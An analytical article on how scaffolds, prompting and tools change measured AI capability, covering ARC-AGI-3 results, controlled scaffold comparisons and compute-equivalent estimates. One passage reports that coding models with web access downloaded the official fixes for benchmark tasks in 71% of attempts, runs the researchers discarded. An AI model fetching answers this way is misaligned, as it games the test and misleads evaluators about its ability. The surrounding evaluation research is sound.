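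The action counts are for the adapter, with which Astra at max effort beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game, but now describes a more binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If that also holds in the Standard harness, squaring the efficiency contributes little to the gap between the scaffolds, and most of the gap comes from levels that Astra completed with one scaffold but not the other.

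ARC Prize's count of solved games supports the same conclusion. Across public and semi-private games and all effort settings, both scaffolds solved the same game at the same setting in 167 cases. If ARC Prize ran every combination of the 80 games and six settings, there were 480 cases, and at least one scaffold failed in about two thirds of them. On the semi-private games, that must nearly always have been the Standard harness, because the adapter scored close to 100% on them.

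On the 167 cases that both scaffolds solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster. Tokens and time are smooth measures with no pass mark, so a harsh scoring rule can't have produced these gains. The comparison leaves out all the games that Astra could finish only in the adapter, so it may well understate the benefit.

The order of the levels is the remaining possible source of magnification. In the simplified seven-level game, if the model matches human efficiency and has the same chance of success on every level, a score of 62.7% corresponds to a success rate of about 91% per level, and 98.6% to about 99.7%. Measured per level, the gain at max effort would be 9 points instead of 36, and the metric-artifact explanation would account for most of its apparent size. The per-level failure rate would still have fallen about thirtyfold, which is a large improvement.

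Alternatively, Astra in the Standard harness may have understood some games completely and others not at all. The chain of levels would then have no magnifying effect, and the score would track the number of games it had worked out. ARC Prize's remark about a binary pattern supports this view, as does an earlier result in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of the game TR87 without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model run Python code to search its own history. On the game BP35 it scored 0.0% either way. Level-by-level completion rates from the two Astra runs would show which account is closer to the truth.

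### Hidden ability or a different test

OpenAI thinks the generic scaffold hid what its model could do. It argues that benchmarks measure choices about settings, prompts and scaffolds along with the model, and that developers who want to know how a model performs in real use should test it with the settings in OpenAI's own products, ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize's response has changed over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper announced that official scores would use no harness, since "future AGI systems will not need task-specific external handholding". The official setup was still a scaffold, with its own system prompt and memory rules. The paper's main evidence against special scaffolds was that they didn't transfer reliably. Researchers who built them around three public games got excellent results on some of the other public games and nothing on others, which is where the contrast between TR87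 and BP35 comes from.

That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter. Its features are general, and it scored above 96% on 55 games that OpenAI had not seen. According to The Decoder, foundation co-founder François Chollet said in July that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every user of an interface. He saw "a potential parity issue" if providers used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

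By September ARC Prize had decided to publish both results because they serve different purposes. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its provider designed for it. It still holds that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness.

The disagreement is about whether choosing what to remember is part of the ability under test. If it is, the adapter does part of the tested work for the model, and the jump from 62.7% to 98.6% is partly a change in what the test measures. If it isn't, the Standard harness imposes a handicap that no human tester faced, since people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's side is stronger for forecasting what deployed models can do, because users get the model with its memory features. The evidence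 also fits a latent capability better than a new one. The adapter contains no knowledge about the games, so the ability to work out their rules must have come from the model.

### The record in one scaffold

The best official scores since the benchmark's release, all from the semi-private games with ARC Prize's minimal setup, are:

| Model | Score | Square root of score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 7% |
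| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 79% |

Opus 4.6 led when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. Progress was not steady at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both later models. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported the first score above 1%. Opus 5 followed on 24 July and Astra on 3 September.

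The last column takes the square root of each score to undo the square in the formula. If a model completed every level with the same efficiency, the square root of its score would be that efficiency, and the record would look like a fairly even rise. But the models at the bottom of the table scored low because they rarely completed levels, not because they completed them all slowly, so the square root is probably the wrong correction. The number of finished games also rose abruptly. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model completed five public games that no model had beaten before, which brought the total to six of 25, as The Decoder reported.

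Even these results aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize updated its system prompt around the release of Opus 4.8, after seeing that GPT and Gemini models behaved differently from others under the original. It tested Opus 5 only at high effort because the testing window was short. The Decoder also describes a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, part of the gap between 7.8% and 30.2% would come from elicitation, although both models officially ran under the same conditions.

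The most widely repeated comparison mixed two scaffolds. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports set that figure beside Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW, which admits its own launch coverage made the same mistake, gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold rise.

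ARC Prize's table has no run of Sol with the Provider Adapter, so we can't tell how much of the 92-point jump came from elicitation. If the model change is counted first, the new model added 55 points and the new scaffold added 37. But OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games. If they had added as much on the semi-private ones, Sol would have scored about 33% with the adapter, and the move to Astra would account for 67 points instead of 55.

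## Controlled comparisons of scaffolds across many models

GPT-6 Astra's 36-point gap between scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 comes from one model on one benchmark. Other researchers have run many models through several scaffolds on other tasks. Some found gaps nearly as large, and others found almost none.

### The design, and the control it needs

In the basic design, researchers run the same model weights on the same tasks with different scaffolds and compare the pass rates. Only the tasks that one scaffold passes and the other fails help show which is better. Researchers usually get a confidence interval by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of tasks from the test set, with replacement and equal in size to the original set, recompute the difference in pass rates, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the 95% interval. If it includes zero, the scaffolds may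 be equally good.

Many published comparisons report no uncertainty interval and rest on a single run of each model in each scaffold, even though an agent rarely does the same thing twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds on those tasks and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped the outcome (from pass to fail or the reverse) on a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same setup also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%.

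These flip rates limit what a small test can show. Two runs on 45 tasks give different results on about six of them. If all six favour the same scaffold, the probability of such a lopsided split by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. If only five tasks differ and all favour the same scaffold, it is 6%. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five.

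The scaffolds also need the same internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the network. Otherwise, a scaffold with a web tool would have looked much better at programming than one without.

### Large gaps on GAIA

For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested each of five models in each of three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts per question. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

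The baseline scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and action. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, then checks the answer and sends it back if necessary. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a single plan without tools and follows it from a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions (Level 2), calculated from Starace's counts. It leaves out attempts that a software defect cut short.

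| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

The study's main result is the 28-point gap for Opus. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The Claude models fit that prediction on the 53 easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of all. The scaffold's effect differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction.

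The most serious of this result's three weaknesses is that the scaffolds had different tools. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The ReAct baseline kept the tools of the software package it came from, which included a web browser but no search tool or editor. A search tool could help a lot by itself on questions about facts that are somewhere online. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of planning with the effect of better tools, as Starace acknowledges.

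The two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Between them, Opus's scores differed by no more than 1 point and Sonnet's by no more than 3, while Haiku scored 26 points lower when it had to follow a single plan. Among the Claude models, this fits the original prediction. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 11 points, so we can't conclude that the choice of scaffold never matters for strong models. The evidence that Opus is especially sensitive to the scaffold comes from the comparison with unequal tools.

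The size of the gap depends on how the analysis treats the software defect. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read, which ended 314 attempts, all with Claude models in the planning scaffolds. Starace's main analysis counts these as wrong answers, which gives Opus a gap of 14 points on the harder questions. The "robust" analysis drops them, and the gap doubles to 28. The defect affected runs long enough for the software to compress their history, and these probably came from hard questions. If so, dropping them makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are, and the true gap for Opus probably lies between the two figures.

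Starace had also planned to let the models reason before each reply, but switched this off to save money. A model that reasons before replying can plan without being told to, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied something that users normally get anyway. Liu and Han found a hint of this with a small Qwen model on their 45 hardest tasks. Switching off its reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in the barest scaffold, but made no clear difference in the two fuller ones.

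### Small gaps between production scaffolds

Developers of coding agents put most of their engineering into the scaffold, so the popular products might well differ at least as much as Starace's three designs. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three open-source products, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which covers command-line work such as fixing bugs and building software. They used two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, and gave all the scaffolds nearly the same system prompt.

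Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%. For a given model, the scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, and the 95% interval for even the largest difference ran from 0 to 18. The paper's separate count of failures includes slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points, still well within the noise of a 50-task test. The scaffolds differed more on the eight tasks that asked for new code, where OpenHands-SDK succeeded 69% of the time and the others 38%, but that is 11 successes against 6, each out of 16 attempts.

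The scaffolds differed far more in how much text they processed. With the Qwen model, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. Vats and Golev suggest that costs would differ by a similar factor, which seems too high. OpenCode's totals include cached tokens, which the provider has already processed and sells at a discount, and the two programs count tokens differently. Liu and Han priced each kind of token separately. Their most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model, but under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5.

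Liu and Han's larger test gives the most precise estimate of the difference in pass rates. They compared Claude Code and OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and almost nothing else. Across four models and 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Even with Claude Opus 5.5, which might work better in Claude Code because Anthropic makes both, Claude Code's lead was about 2 points and not statistically significant.

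All-or-nothing scoring makes these null results more informative, because it would have magnified a small improvement in the reliability of each step. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, passed about 83% of the 445 tasks in every scaffold, with differences of no more than about 3 points. If a task had 20 independent steps, a 3-point difference in the pass rate would mean a difference of only about 0.2 points per step. The model was therefore almost equally reliable at each step in all three scaffolds, unless gains at some steps hid losses at others.

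Successive releases of one scaffold come close to providing the graded series of changes that single comparisons lack, and they also show no sudden jump. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of a coding scaffold, which brought no significant gain for a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use. In their own check, the number of the 45 hardest problems that Claude Opus 5 solved differed by at most one between a year-old release of Claude Code and the current one.

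METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result for longer tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally estimates it with its own general scaffolds, ReAct and a more elaborate one called Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions. A METR researcher tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is no evidence that either is better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it did worse if anything, though not significantly. The researcher also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the estimate barely changed.

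These tests answer part of a common complaint. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the recent gain in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR missed it by not using them. A reply to the essay points out that METR has tested both. But agents do METR's tasks without human help, while programmers check on Claude Code as it works and correct it. A scaffold could make that collaboration much better without changing the score of an agent working alone.

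### Exceptions that belong to one pairing

Liu and Han did find large effects in particular combinations of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the 445 tasks. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each reply. When the model reached it, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. OpenCode ended 34 attempts that way, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, 99 of OpenCode's 146 attempts on the affected tasks passed, up from 86, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.076).

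With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the 45 hardest tasks. On the other 445 tasks, it led by less than 2 points. Someone who had tested only this model on only the hard tasks would have reported a jump from better elicitation.

Post-training on a particular scaffold can create larger effects. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code on CORE-Bench may be another example.

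### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

If better models need less help, the elicitation gap should close by itself. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) argues that they do need less, using data from the business software company Ramp, which ran coding agents in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a command line. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.8% of tasks in its own scaffold and 71.2% in the generic one. Claude Fable 5.2 did 0.4 points worse in the generic scaffold. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, which score lower on a general index of ability, each did 9.8 points worse.

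The trend across all 13 models is weak. Ability explains 30% of the variation in the losses, with a p-value of 0.051. Some models of similar ability had quite different losses, such as Muse Wonder (ability 41, 0.8 points lost) and GPT-6.1 Terra (ability 42, 9.8 points lost). micjm also had no reruns to show how much the solve rates vary by chance. But the figures for the strongest models agree with Liu and Han's, since Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code.

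*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers indirect support. It used data on 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations to predict full benchmark results from a small subset of the tasks. When the scaffold changed, the predicted scores became unreliable but the predicted ranking held up. The stable ranking is consistent with a gap that closes as models improve, because strong models would lose least in a poor scaffold, but also with a scaffold that adds the same number of points to every model.

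Scores are also capped at 100%, so a stronger model can gain fewer points from a scaffold that helps all models equally. On the tests of social reasoning described below, scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini by 26 points, from 49% to 75%, and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash by only 11, from 76% to 87%. But they removed a nearly equal share of each model's errors, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. Gemini's gain came almost entirely from one of the four tests, where it had been guessing. The scaffolds made it slightly worse on two of the tests it already did well on.

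Gemini's results suggest that the gap closes only for help that a model can provide for itself. A strong model can plan, check its work and follow an answer format without instructions, so scaffolds that add these things do little for it. But even a strong model can't recover information that the scaffold discards, which may be why the adapter on ARC-AGI-3 still helped GPT-6 Astra so much. If so, Starace's 28 points for Opus could come from a search tool that the baseline lacked as easily as from planning. Rerunning the baseline with equal tools and reasoning switched on would test this.

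The comparisons also measure only the differences between the scaffolds tested, which may be smaller than the full elicitation gap. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent score the same, but a third scaffold could still beat both.

### Scaffolds built by AI systems

Searching for better scaffolds by hand is slow, and researchers have begun using models to do it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to build scaffolds for weaker ones, whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A typical question asks where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away. Each builder model received 195 questions with answers, about 5% of the total, and could write any program around the target model. Qian and colleagues then scored the scaffold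 on a hidden test set.

GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 across the four benchmarks when called directly with a plain prompt. It averaged 0.763 in 57 scaffolds by various builders, all of which beat the plain prompt. The best of these, built by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912, compared with 0.939 for a scaffold designed by people. Even the scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini built for itself averaged 0.681.

Much of the gain came from giving the model less to do. All the scaffolds enforced an answer format, and nearly all sorted questions by benchmark and handled each group separately. More than half included a deterministic solver, ordinary code that works out some answers by fixed rules. On the benchmark BigToM, builders found that most answers follow from whether a character saw a change happen, and the scaffolds GPT-5.5 built got essentially every question right. The plain prompt had scored 0.503 on these two-choice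 questions, which is about chance. The new score is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.4-mini understands beliefs, because code now does part of the reasoning.

The study also varied the builder's reasoning effort. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.711 at low effort, 0.793 at medium, 0.807 at high and 0.856 at the highest setting. The rise is gradual, with no sign of a threshold.

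In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) set a harder test with ARC-AGI-3. A model wrote a complete scaffold for itself, then twice played five development games, received the scores and logs, and revised its code. They ran all three versions on the five development games and on 20 other public games that the model had never received feedback on. They tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts at each, for a total of 27 development runs and 2,025 game evaluations.

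From the first version to the last, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the 20 unseen games, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. Fifteen of the 27 lines improved on those games and twelve got worse. One version by GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 29 to 54 after a revision changed how it budgeted actions and managed its memory. Another line with the same model fell from 44 to 22 when its revisions cut costs. Some of this variation is noise, since ten runs of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of 4 points, and the study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more.

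The models never kept the old version, even when it was better. When Lehmann and Vahdati picked whichever of the three versions had scored highest on the development games, the average gain on the unseen games rose to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

The 2.80 points measure only the gain from revising a scaffold the model had already built. The first versions scored anywhere from zero to near the ceiling, and the study didn't run the bare models for comparison. Qian and colleagues measured the whole gain over a plain prompt, which includes most of the easy improvements. So the studies contradict each other less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

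The small gain also doesn't mean that the scaffolds had reached their limit. Claude Opus 5 averaged 40 on the 20 unseen games with the scaffolds it had revised itself. With Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague developed by hand, the same model at the same effort scored 100 on every public game. Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing its strategy, so some of its lead may not transfer to other games. Tycho also keeps a full record of play and calls the model hundreds of times per game, while Opus 5's scaffolds relied on code written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times.

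Good scaffolds did not help the weaker models either. When Lehmann and Vahdati gave scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol to its weaker relatives Terra and Luna, their scores did not rise. Sol itself scored near zero in scaffolds written by Claude Sonnet.

### Missing parts, long tasks and transfer

The large gaps in these studies usually occur where the weaker scaffold lacks an identifiable part. Liu and Han describe five scaffolds whose scores on one model differed by 27.4 points. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gain of 54 points from the connection alone. OpenCode's failure to continue a cut-off reply is a smaller example, and the ReAct baseline's lack of a search tool may be another. These cases resemble the step that is impossible without a tool, where the metric-artifact explanation explains little. Mature products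 such as Claude Code and OpenCode all let a model read files, edit them, run commands and see the results, so none of them lacks such a part.

Task length is a less convincing explanation. Errors have more chances to accumulate in long tasks, and Starace's gaps were mostly wider on the harder questions. But METR found no difference between scaffolds on tasks that take people hours. Liu and Han chose the 45 hardest tasks because they expected scaffolds to matter most there, and found no difference between any two scaffolds when averaging over seven models. Longer tasks widen the gap between scaffolds only if the scaffolds already differ in reliability per step.

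How far a scaffold's gain carries over to other tasks seems to depend on how general the missing part it supplies is. The scaffolds that Qian and colleagues tested scored on average only 2 points lower on hidden questions than on the 195 that the builders saw, but the hidden questions came from the same four benchmarks and could be solved with the same rules. On ARC-AGI-3, where every game has its own rules, about a third of the gain from revision carried over to new games, and even that third is uncertain. OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost disappeared on easier tasks of the same type. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on CORE-Bench but made no measurable difference on METR's tasks, though it was compared with a different scaffold in each case.

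The best evidence for a jump that carries over to new tasks is still the adapter on ARC-AGI-3, whose general memory features worked on games new to its developers. But the same kind of feature helps much less in programming. mini-SWE-agent has no way to shorten a long history, and with Qwen3.8-27B it overflowed the model's context window on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. Liu and Han found that the other scaffolds, which do summarise the history, failed most of those tasks too. A coding agent can recover much of its work by rereading the files it has changed, while a player in ARC-AGI-3 has no such record.

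## Prompting and tool experiments, and the attempt to express their gains as training compute

Tests of agent scaffolds mostly compare recent models that are all fairly large. Earlier experiments on prompting and tool use tried the same technique on models of very different sizes, and many techniques helped only the larger ones. Those experiments also supplied data for estimating how much extra training compute would produce the same gain as a technique, so that better elicitation and greater scale could be measured in the same unit.

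### Techniques that need a large model

Chain-of-thought prompting originally meant showing a model a few solved problems, with the reasoning written out, before asking the question. In the LaMDA results that Wei and colleagues collected, it beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and also began to help only at about 10²³ FLOP.

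Other techniques start to help at very different model sizes. Fine-tuning models to write out the intermediate results of eight-digit additions helped even those with only 40 million parameters. Asking a model whether its own answer was true gave a better estimate of its reliability than standard methods did, but only at 52 billion parameters. Model design also matters, since another team soon got instruction tuning to work in smaller T5 models, which have a different design.

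The model size at which chain of thought starts to work has since fallen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to better methods and to fine-tuning for chain of thought. Developers can also transfer reasoning from a large model to one with orders of magnitude fewer parameters by training the small model on the large one's outputs. The training computation needed may have fallen less than the number of parameters, because developers now train small models on much more text than they did in 2022.

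These thresholds complicate the idea that a gain can be independent of scale. In the earlier example of an eight-step problem, suppose that four models of increasing size all get the answer right 20% of the time when they answer directly, but their accuracy per written step is 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Testing only direct answers would show no progress. If someone discovers chain-of-thought prompting when the fourth model comes out, the score jumps from 20% to 66%. If the technique had existed all along, the four models would have scored 6%, 17%, 43% and 66% with it.

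So a new technique can suddenly reveal capability that built up gradually with scale. The prompt causes the jump, but the earlier growth in scale determines its size. Direct prompting hid the progress, much as a harsh scoring rule can, but re-scoring the direct answers with partial credit might not have revealed it, because the models never wrote out the steps.

### Translating a technique into training compute

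Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results on techniques that improve a model after pretraining. They sorted the techniques into five types:

- tool enhancements, which teach a model to use other programs, such as a web browser
- prompting enhancements, which change the text that the model receives
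- scaffolding enhancements, which structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it
- solution-choice enhancements, which generate several candidate answers and pick one
- data enhancements, which produce more or better material for fine-tuning

The techniques improved scores on different benchmarks, and ten points on one benchmark may mean more than ten on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match it. The calculation has four steps:

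1. Measure the score of a model trained with computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same computation C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting uses Google's PaLM models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the technique improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained all the PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, so training computation grew in proportion to the number of parameters, and 540/62 gives a gain equivalent to about 9 times the training computation. The technique required no extra training, but it made answers up to ten times longer, so inference took more computation.

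The gain from a single technique can vary a lot between tasks. Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, so its gain there is more than 20. On general question answering, it beat a model that took about 7 times as much computation to train. On translation, it barely improved despite having a translation system, so its gain there is about 1.

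The table gives one example of each type, with the estimates from the review.

| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Scaffolding | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
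| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Solution choice | over 26 on maths | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Orca, a small model trained on larger models' explanations | Data | about 10 on a range of tasks | about 2.5% | unchanged |

The best-known version of the finding comes from a summary of the same title by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and collaborated on the review. Epoch AI writes that some techniques can match 5 to 20 times more training compute at under 1% of the cost. Further down, it gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times and a one-time cost of less than 10%, often less than 0.1%.

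The low compute figures cover only one-time computation, not human work or inference compute, which the table shows can rise two-hundredfold. One method in the review trained a verifier on human judgements of each step in a solution. The one-time computation was about 0.001% of pretraining compute, but the data included 800,000 judgements, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

### Where the estimates are weak

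Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they say that individual estimates are noisy. They usually had to settle for a lower bound, found by looking for a larger plain model that did worse than a smaller model with the technique. Where they could not find a suitable pair, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. If r times as much computation adds s points to the score, and the technique adds t points, then

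gain = r^(t/s)

For the verifier trained on individual steps, 200 times as much computation added 20 points and the technique added 8, which gives a gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8. The formula becomes unreliable when s, the number of points added by extra computation, is close to zero, because it divides by s. For PaLM with fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text and a majority vote over several answers, it gave a gain of 1,200,000 on MATH, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems, and 6 on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge gain may show only that extra scale helps little on that benchmark.

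Other problems push the estimates up. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, which made scaling look less effective than it is and chain of thought look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with more recent models and found smaller gains. The teams that invented the techniques also chose many of the benchmarks. InstructGPT's gain of over 3,900 was measured by human preferences, which its post-training directly optimised, and it showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

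For many agent scaffolds the calculation cannot be done. A language model without tools cannot run code or browse the web however large it is, so C′ doesn't exist. This is the missing-step case again. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for it and suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead, as later studies did.

### Does the conversion bring back the metric-artifact explanation?

Converting a technique's gain into training compute removes the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Steps 1 to 3 all use the same scoring rule, so a steep rule magnifies the gain from the technique and the gain from scale alike. This holds even though a technique worth nine times the training compute seems to belong on the scale axis, where their analysis applies.

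Under S = pⁿ, a larger plain model matches the enhanced one exactly when they have the same p, regardless of the number of steps. If a plain model would need ten times the training compute to match the model with the checking scaffold in the earlier 20-step example, the compute-equivalent gain is 10 whether testers score whole tasks or single steps.

This holds only if both rules put models in the same order. Exact match and edit distance may not, because a technique can bring wrong answers closer to the right one without producing more right answers. Two models of quite different ability can also both score zero on a benchmark with few problems, which makes a match between their scores meaningless. Computing the gain for one technique under a harsh rule and a gentle one would be a good test of whether it works like extra scale. Davidson and colleagues did not do this, though they include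 one technique with a smooth measure.

That technique, RETRO, lets a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts text. On web text, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval did better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, a gain of about 8. The gain was 43 on text from Wikipedia, but retrieval hardly helped on one of the other datasets. Performance was measured by perplexity, which has no pass mark, so a harsh scoring rule can't explain these gains. They may still reflect a change in what the test measures, because the database contributes to the predictions.

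Converting the gain to training compute doesn't show whether it was sudden, since a new prompt skips the models that someone could train between C and 9C. Some techniques can be applied in increasing amounts, however. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode generates many candidate programs and submits a few. With a million candidates per problem, a 300-million-parameter model beat a 9-billion-parameter model that had 1,000 candidates, a gain equivalent to over 100 times the training compute. Running the small model with 10,000 or 100,000 candidates would show how the gain builds up, though it came from a thousand times more sampling.

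### Post-training and scaffolding on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) ran a more controlled test that separated the effect of OpenAI's post-training from the effect of METR's own scaffolds. The GPT-4 figures that Aschenbrenner quotes come from this test. METR tested the GPT-4 base model, the first release and the June 2023 update. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model, so a difference in score might not have come from post-training.

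The simplest scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. METR then switched to OpenAI's chat format, and later added tools for editing files, browsing the web and handling images. In the fullest version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a reward model chose one. The reward model was another copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The 195 tasks covered programming, system administration, web research and estimation, and the model could use up to 500,000 tokens on each.

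The base model solved 5% of the tasks (±2), and the June 2023 version solved 30% (±6) in the same simple scaffold. METR's additions raised this to 38% (±6), but the increase was not statistically significant. Aschenbrenner puts the first release at about 20%, which would make the steps roughly 15, 10 and 8 points. The apparent leap from 5% to nearly 40% was therefore a series of smaller gains, and most of the increase came from post-training.

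The gain from post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the fullest scaffold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so post-training may have been equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model and METR put less work into its GPT-3.5 agents.

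Two of METR's choices may have exaggerated the gain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and a base model that knows which command to run may still fail if it writes the command in the wrong format. METR also dropped some types of task on which an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded, which favours tasks on which these particular agents perform differently. The gain may also be understated, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and a team with access to the weights might have got a larger gain.

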